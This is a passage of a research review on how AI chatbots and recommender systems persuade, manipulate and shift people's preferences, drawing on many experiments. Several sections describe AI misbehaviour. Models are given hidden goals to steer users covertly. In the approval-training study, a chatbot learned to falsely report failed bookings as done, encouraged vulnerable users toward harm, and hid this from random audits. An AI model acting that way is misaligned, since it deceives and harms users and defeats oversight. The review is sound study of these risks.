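Tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same words, and often they don't. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 American political ads on about 34,000 people in 2020. The average ad moved a candidate's rating by around 0.05 on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little between viewers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared eight strategies for getting people to sign petitions. The best raised signing by 23.7 percentage points and the worst by 16.2, so even the worst strategy had about two thirds of the effect of the best.

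Profiles are also noisy. GPT-4's guesses at personality are 59 percent accurate, so by the formula given earlier for two equal groups, tailoring messages to them would capture only 18 percent of the gain possible with perfect knowledge. If the right message beats the wrong one by 4 points, tailoring would add 0.36 points over a general message.

Tailoring can also weaken a message, because words that appeal to the reader's personality leave less room for the argument. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, found that matching messages to personality gave inconsistent results when the model could vary the content freely, and worked reliably only when every version had to keep the core features of the product or action. Teeny acknowledges that readers may also find a very personal message creepy. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art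 of Persuasion?* (2026) reports Teeny's view that AI is, for now, more useful for choosing whom to show an advertisement than for personalising its content.

Tailoring works better when it is based on tests of which messages work on whom than when it is based on guesses. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) first measured how political messages worked on different groups, then sent each group the message that had worked best on people like them. On one policy issue this was at least 70 percent more persuasive than the alternatives, but on another it had no advantage. Sorting people by more than one characteristic added nothing. The method requires records of how people respond to messages, which platforms have and buyers of profiles lack.

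### When knowing the person matters

Tailoring a nudge should help a lot when the same message pushes people in opposite directions. In 2007 Wesley Schultz and colleagues told roughly 290 Californian households how much electricity their neighbours used. Heavy users cut back, but households that had been using less than average began to use more. When the researchers added a smiling face to the light users' notes, the increase disappeared. They could sort the households by meter readings alone, without estimating anyone's personality.

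Whether a message is useful can also depend on the person's situation. A student who has already filed for financial aid gains nothing from a reminder, while one who is stuck on the third page of the form needs help with that page. Similarly, in the petition experiments, the chatbot's effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A campaign that knows who its supporters are can focus on them without tailoring the wording to each person.

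Timing may matter most for nudges that lose their effect with repetition. Suppose someone takes a pill every day and forgets one dose in ten. An app without data about the user sends 30 reminders a month, 27 of them useless, and the user soon starts swiping them away. If the app can use the phone's movements and a calendar to predict which days the user is likely to forget, such as travel days, it might send five reminders and catch most of the three lapses. Each reminder is no more persuasive than before, but the user has less reason to ignore it.

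## How far can a conversation with an AI move people to act?

Unlike a reminder or an advertisement, a chatbot can answer objections. In a study of nearly 77,000 British adults, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with an AI model to a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41 percent more than its message did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 shifted them 52 percent more.

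### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues, and the researchers told the models which side to argue. On average, opinion moved 9.4 points further than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

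Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, and training with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a mass of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. Both differences were larger than the 0.43 points gained from tailoring.

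The researchers also trained a chatbot directly for persuasion. They used some 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. The exercise app learned which notifications to send in much the same way. The method raised the opinion shift produced by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Anyone can download the small model, so safeguards on the big companies' chatbots would not stop a determined campaigner.

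The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims. Of the eight instructions tested, the one telling the AI to use facts and evidence produced the most claims and moved opinion furthest. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Some techniques that campaigners favour, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as possible.

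Chatbots that made more claims also made more false ones. Across all conversations, an automated fact-checker, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, its accuracy fell from 78 percent to 62 percent. They estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, by their estimate.

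The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, an account of the study by the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests that a model producing many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. A company that rewards a chatbot only for persuasion could therefore make it less truthful without asking it to lie.

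### From opinions to signatures

A participant can shift their rating on a 100-point scale without giving anything up. To measure action, Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, published in April 2026. Each participant talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, without revealing that aim, to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, accept updates from the organisation and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

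In the first experiment, the conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points over a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. The gain was 19.7 points in the second experiment, which mostly used strategies designed to prompt action.

Effects were smaller when people had to give money or effort. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation behind the petition only 8 pence more than the control group did, from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. When they could earn money for the organisation by clicking the screen up to 100 times, they made 2.3 more clicks, and this difference was no longer clear when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

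The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither differed significantly from zero. With so few points, and strategies that differed little in their effect on signing, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate link.

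The comparison between strategies is stronger evidence. In the first experiment, facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations and other instructions raised it by 0.07, but both increased signing by about the same amount. In the second, facts were the least effective way to get signatures. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act did better, at 21.2 points.

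The researchers attribute this to a difference between changing minds and mobilising supporters. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A campaign can gain a lot from such conversations without converting many opponents.

### Against professional persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI models and increasingly skilled people could persuade. Participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

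| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

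The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54 percent more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limits in place, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This suggests that the AI won by supplying more material, and that it might have a smaller advantage in speech, which takes longer to deliver, though the researchers tested only text.

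Participants were poor at judging the accuracy of a persuader's claims. Their sense that the persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false.

In the last experiment, participants talked with an AI or a human canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The canvassers had to type, which is not how fundraisers usually work, and they may do better in person.

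Most of the effect faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be chance. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. This fading matters to anyone who wants lasting change, but not to a fundraiser who collects the money on the day.

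### Do manipulative tactics work better?

The persuaders in those experiments mostly used arguments and information. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that uses tactics such as false urgency or appeals to fear has more success. The Google DeepMind team recruited 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants chose between two invented investment funds or two invented food supplements, or took a side on a public policy.

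There were three conditions. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them to the riskier fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked with the same model when it had the goal but no such instructions, and had orders not to invent facts or deceive. A control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments and never met the model. The table shows how many of those who began on the other side ended up on the side that the model or the cards promoted:

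| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, an automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it did not. But the difference in how many people changed sides was small enough to be due to chance, as it was in finance. In health, the AI was more successful with the instructions. Without them, it did no better than the cards, perhaps because the cards took the form of reviews from other users, and because people found the chatbot repetitive and unhelpful about health.

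Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while casting doubt on other sources of information and blaming an out-group were associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model may use guilt because the person is already resisting. The judge also matched human raters only 57 percent of the time on borderline cases.

The results for actions were weaker than those for opinions. About 34 percent of the card group agreed to sign a petition on the promoted side, compared with 39 to 40 percent of those who had talked to the AI. This gain of 5 to 7 points is much smaller than the gains of 12.8 and 19.7 points in the British petition experiments. The petitions and procedures differed, and so did the control groups. The card group had read arguments, while the British control groups had chatted about recycling, so written arguments alone might have produced some of the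 larger British gains.

In finance, the share of participants who staked a small bonus on their chosen portfolio rose from 52 percent to 60 percent with the hidden goal and 62 percent with manipulation. Donations and spending on supplement trials barely changed. Indian participants were less likely than others to strengthen their views on health and policy, but more likely to commit to an action.

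An earlier and much smaller experiment also found that elaborate tactics made little difference. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people discussed purchases and personal conflicts with a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim, or one with a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics, and then rated their options. In the financial scenarios, the odds of preferring the secretly promoted option were 5.2 times as high with the hidden aim as with the neutral assistant, and 8.0 times as high with the added tactics. For personal conflicts, the figures were 5.5 and 5.7. If 20 percent of people preferred that option after neutral advice, odds 5.2 times as high would mean that about 57 percent preferred it after talking to the assistant with a hidden aim.

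The researchers found no clear evidence that the psychological tactics helped overall. The choices were hypothetical and the stakes low, so the large ratios show how easily people change a rating in a game, and may be less informative about how they make decisions with their own money.

### Steering a purchase

The best evidence on purchases comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. They used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so choosing at random would produce a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

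| How the shop promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Putting a book first did little to change how often people chose it, but having the chatbot argue for it nearly tripled that rate. Labels lowered the rate, though the drop could be due to chance. Only 22 percent of people who talked to the openly persuasive version without labels said afterwards that they had noticed any bias, compared with 15 percent for the version told to hide its aim. But hiding the aim reduced the sales gained through persuasion by about a third.

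The researchers then offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues took this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group.

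But most people in every group valued their book at less than a dollar. Choices between things people hardly care about are easy to redirect, and many everyday purchases are like that. The result is much weaker evidence about whether a chatbot could persuade someone to buy the wrong house.

### Who starts the conversation?

All these experiments paid people for their attention. The political conversations with AI and expert persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, longer than most people would spend discussing policy with a stranger. Few people agreed to chat with Chen and colleagues' bot, even for a dollar. AI's influence may therefore be limited more by exposure than by persuasiveness. This limit might not apply to an assistant that people already use every day.

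Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested that idea. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' assistant was instructed to argue quietly against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

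Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a ballot on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the quiet persuasion would have shifted about 1 percent of the votes, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the open conversation would have shifted 21 percent.

The assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered it, even though the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. When only a third had encountered the subject by the fifth week, the researchers also added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Politics is a small part of what people ask AI about. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude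 models, showing that about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. About one in 10,000 conversations involved a request for a voting recommendation.

Lack of exposure explained only part of the gap. Among people the assistant did reach, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Users whose habits offered more openings encountered the arguments more than twice as often, but did not change their minds more. A passing mention leaves little room for the many claims that make the model persuasive. Quiet conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

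Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, so an operator that pushed harder would risk losing them. The experiment may overstate the assistant's power to persuade, because few Americans have fixed views on basic income, which should have made persuasion easier. But it may also understate that power, because the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train its model to persuade, and could do so for years.

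An assistant has a much better chance to influence people when they raise the subject themselves. Salvi and colleagues report that 30 to 45 percent of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. People also ask chatbots for personal advice. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45 percent consulted a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, though this was a small group of heavy users. The five-day study of personalised chatbots by Akbulut and colleagues cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

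An assistant does not influence the people who consult it if it mostly agrees with them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 422 people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, which had no instructions to push them either way, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without a discussion.

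People rated the AI's advice as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advice, but their decisions did not differ detectably. They gave charity an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. When the researchers asked the model directly to make the decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers did, and endorsed the user's own plan 87 percent of the time.

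The bookshop's chatbot could also rely on its users to raise the subject, and it had instructions from a sponsor. With both, it did not face the shortage of opportunities to persuade that limited the political assistant. The same combination exists wherever a company runs an adviser and earns more from some answers than from others.

Advice can also shift decisions when nobody is trying to sell anything. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions chose a portfolio and then saw a cautious or aggressive recommendation from an AI. Those who revised their choice typically moved about halfway towards the recommendation. Two leading models made substantially different recommendations when given the same information, so two savers in the same position could end up taking different risks with their pensions just because they consulted different assistants.

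## Do systems that learn from people also change what people want?

The chatbots that promoted petitions and books had targets that somebody had chosen. A feed designed only to maximise clicks has no such target, but it can still change what its users want, because people may click more once their tastes have changed. When a system causes a lasting change in what the people it serves or studies want, researchers call the change a preference shift.

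### Raising the score by changing the person

Suppose a feed can show a reader calm posts or sensational ones. Calm posts get 10 clicks a day. Sensational posts get 8 on the first day because the reader doesn't much like them, but the daily number rises by one each day, up to 14, as the reader gets used to them.

| Days the system plans ahead | Clicks from calm posts | Clicks from sensational posts |
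|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | 63 |
| 10 | 100 | 119 |

A system that plans one day ahead shows calm posts. One that plans ten days ahead shows sensational posts, because by the fifth day it has made up the three clicks it loses on the first two. Its designers never asked it to change the reader. You can't tell from the clicks whether the reader is worse off, since someone who slowly learns to enjoy opera would produce the same numbers.

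Planning only one day ahead doesn't fully protect the reader. A bandit, the kind of algorithm behind the Fitbit nudges, occasionally tries its options at random. Sensational posts earn more than calm ones from the fourth sensational day onwards, so the bandit will eventually switch to them if the reader's taste for them doesn't fade between tries.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) illustrates the general problem with a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better, but also by changing its users or driving some away until those who remain are easier to predict. A learner that sees only the immediate result of each choice normally can't discover that changing its users would help.

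Krueger and colleagues showed that the protection can disappear without any change to the score. They used population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy was still short-sighted, but the selection favoured copies whose earlier choices had made later predictions easier. On a simulated news site, recommenders trained this way changed users' interests earlier, faster and further. The simulation was built so that recommendations change people, so the result doesn't show how strongly real news sites do. The researchers also tried moving the learners between groups of users, so that no learner could benefit from its own past influence, but this worked only in their simplest tests and not on the simulated news site.

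Ordinary product testing selects in much the same way. Suppose a company runs two versions of a feed for ten days, each planning one day ahead, and keeps the one that gets more clicks. If one version happens to favour sensational posts, it can win by up to 119 clicks to 100, and the company will have unintentionally chosen a feed that changes users' tastes.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders on the same simulated users. A recommender that planned for long-term engagement drove the users' preferences towards a single spot, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. The baseline was how preferences would drift if people saw random posts. On the paper's measure of unwanted change, the long-term planner did 35 percent worse than the short-sighted recommender, which did 40 percent worse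 than one penalized for pulling users away from the baseline. The researchers noted that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind happens in practice.

### Which preferences should count?

An engineer who wanted to prevent such shifts would have to decide whether to use the reader's judgment from before or after the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of Bob, whom a system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the exposure at −100 today, but at +100 once it had turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

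If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, then over any period longer than two steps it scores highest by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. If it always judges by his initial opinions, it doesn't try to change his views. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely, even if he would otherwise have come to doubt them. The researchers compared eight such rules. Each either rewarded influence that people might reasonably object to or was so cautious that in many situations it didn't let the system do anything.

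Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same ratings can make the influence look welcome. For example, the ratings would fit a man who dreads running and comes to love it. Objecting to what happens to Bob therefore requires a judgment about how the system changed him, as well as his ratings.

### A model that helps to produce its own data

When users change, companies usually retrain their models on recent data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the model itself caused the change. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on defaults that the previous one helped cause.

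Perdomo and colleagues' simplest formula can be applied to a bank that forecasts loan defaults. Suppose 60 percent of a group of borrowers would default if the forecast had no effect on them, and every point by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent adds a fifth of a point to the default rate. If the bank forecasts 60 percent, 62 percent default. It retrains and forecasts 62 percent, and 62.4 percent default. The forecasts settle at 62.5 percent, where forecast and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, because retraining no longer changes the model. They proved that retraining reaches a stable point if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, the model may never settle.

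The stable forecast looks accurate, but it doesn't have the smallest possible average squared error. The bank would get that by forecasting 66.7 percent, even though only 63.3 percent of the group would then default. The higher forecast would push more people into default, and a group becomes easier to predict as its default rate moves away from 50 percent. Ordinary retraining misses this solution because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the new forecast will change it. A bank that tried many forecasts and kept the one with the smallest error would find the 66.7 percent forecast, and reducing its error this way would leave its borrowers worse off.

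Retraining can be stable even when a model strongly influences what it predicts. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers cases where part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of an item. He proves that retraining then converges on the direction of that part, however strong the model's influence, provided the training is suitably regularised, which usually means penalising extreme settings. A feed that retrains on clicks might therefore keep finding good posts. But the theorem describes only where the model ends up, and readers' tastes may still change along the way.

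### Products that look better than they are

A platform can also profit from people's mistaken beliefs without changing what they want. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers a buyer one product at a time and sets the price. Each product is good or bad, and the buyer finds out only by using it. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that some feature hides their faults for a while. An earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), gives credit cards and subscriptions with delayed costs as examples of products that appeal at first.

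Gloss hides a bad product's fault and wears off at a random time. Suppose a buyer takes a month on average to discover the fault when there is no gloss. If gloss lasts a week on average, discovery takes about five weeks, but if it lasts two years, discovery takes about 25 months, and the buyer may keep paying throughout.

In the model, a platform either knows no more than the buyer or can tell from similar customers' data which products are glossy, meaning that any faults take time to show. A platform with this data can steer the buyer away from glossy products and towards ones that are more likely to be good, or it can offer the glossy ones first because nobody will complain for some time. If gloss wears off quickly, offering glossy products first earns little, and both the buyer and the platform gain from the data. If gloss lasts, the platform gains and the buyer loses, and a larger range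 of products makes things worse for the buyer because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

These results depend on one mistake by otherwise rational buyers. They don't realise that the platform can recognise gloss, so they learn nothing from its choice to offer them this product at this price. A buyer who wondered why the platform was pushing a particular credit card would be harder to exploit. The model also assumes a single platform with no rivals, and a buyer who learns only from personal experience. Acemoglu and colleagues show when data would harm buyers under these assumptions, but their model can't show how many real products keep their gloss for years.

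### What happens when researchers change the feed

The best-known tests on real feeds date from the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta to change what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithm's ranking with a chronological feed for three months. People spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not detectably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed about 23,000 Facebook users roughly a third less content from like-minded sources, again with no measurable effect on attitudes. Removing reshared posts or political advertisements had no detectable effect on polarisation either.

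All these experiments took something away from people who had already used the platforms for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the opposite change. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, chosen at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so the researchers could compare switching the algorithm on with switching it off. The table gives the change in percentage points:

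| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the right-hand column are small enough to be due to chance. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

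The last row suggests why the effects didn't reverse. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow them. Those accounts then stayed in their feeds on either setting. After the experiment, people who had tried the algorithm had 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who hadn't. This is a modest, visible preference shift, and it means that tests that only switch an algorithm off can miss what it has already done. Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently from the majority who kept the default. The researchers could adjust only for traits they had measured.

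Other researchers have used browser extensions to re-rank feeds without a platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X for 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). After three days of ordinary use, the extension for one week moved down posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules or, in a parallel experiment, added more of them.

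People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but not in the survey after the experiment. The margin of error for the 2.1-degree change is 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, so the true effect could be very small.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and larger test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. It compared ordinary feeds with five alternatives that, for example, promoted constructive posts or added news from a range of credible outlets. Together the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Seven of the ten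 outcomes specified in advance, including well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence, did not change detectably. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

The effect on use is relevant to the example of calm and sensational posts. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose by about a third of a minute. When Piccardi and colleagues hid hostile posts, they found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. So a feed can't always gain clicks by inflaming people, and where it can't, a system that plans far ahead would have less reason to change its users' tastes.

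Fears about YouTube centre on the "rabbit hole", a series of recommendations that grow more extreme. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of the site and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. The researchers assigned the first video, and participants chose each later one from four recommendations. Some participants saw two recommendations from each side of the issue, while others saw three that leaned the same way as the video they had just watched.

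The slanted menu changed what people watched. Liberal videos' share of what conservatives watched fell by 12 percentage points, about as much as if they had picked at random from the new menu, and liberals' choices moved by half as much. Opinions hardly moved, though the experiments could detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 in one experiment. The fourth experiment gave people sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and the researchers again saw no substantial change in attitudes. When they traced YouTube's own recommendations, extreme videos led on average to slightly more moderate ones. But YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, so its earlier recommendations may have worked differently, and we can't infer the effects of years of watching from sessions that averaged 23 minutes.

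### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested where this can lead in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They let Llama 3 8B, a small model with ordinary safety training, talk to simulated users, retrained it on the users' ratings and repeated the cycle. Llama 3 8B also played the users, though OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in one of the four settings.

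Manipulation appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip, because users who couldn't see the failure rated honest reports of it badly. It also encouraged users who were already drawn to drugs or theft. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and more of these users went ahead.

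In these first tests every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made only some users receptive to it. Even when only 2 percent of users were receptive, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An auditor who read 100 conversations at random would find about two bad ones. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original. Adding safety examples during training helped little. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but sometimes left subtler manipulation.

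The simulated users were easier to tell apart than real ones. The text describing the receptive users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the researchers had decided what each group would reward. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot trained on approval will learn to find and exploit receptive people if they exist and can be recognised. It doesn't show how many real users are both receptive and recognisable. In most of the settings, the chatbot served wishes that users already had, and only its advice to undecided users clearly changed what they did.

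### Wanting more and liking it less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, measured changes in real people. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity, which made it cold and formal or warm and friendship-seeking. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

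After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. People who talked to warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month even as their sense of being understood declined. At the end of the month, they were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their starting levels. A single conversation had no such effect. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and one can increase without the other, as in addiction. The researchers classified 23 percent of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less.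 Warm versions led to about one additional case of this for every 23 people.

The month of conversations brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health. People assigned to talk about their feelings ended up slightly worse off emotionally than people assigned to talk about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so the researchers suspect that the conversations failed to help more than that they did direct harm. More warmth didn't always mean more attachment, as the moderately warm version had the strongest effects and the most effusive one put people off. On the researchers' scale, the typical model released in 2025 is slightly less warm than the moderately warm version.

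Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a system can change what people want, because it randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot. The change was modest, though, and mostly self-reported. Nobody checked whether people sought out more AI companionship afterwards, so whether the change lasts is unknown. Sadness rose most in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and people feel similarly after a pleasant holiday ends.

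The trial also gives a reason to doubt that short-sighted systems are safer. Developers commonly train chatbots on ratings of single conversations, where the warm versions look best. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the Institute's research, warns that this could select features that please people at first and harm them later. In the feed example, a system had to plan several days ahead before changing its reader paid off, but in the trial, a developer who looked only at the first day would choose the version that people become attached to.

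### What short experiments can miss

Some changes may take longer than any of these trials lasted. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take far more than a few weeks to change.

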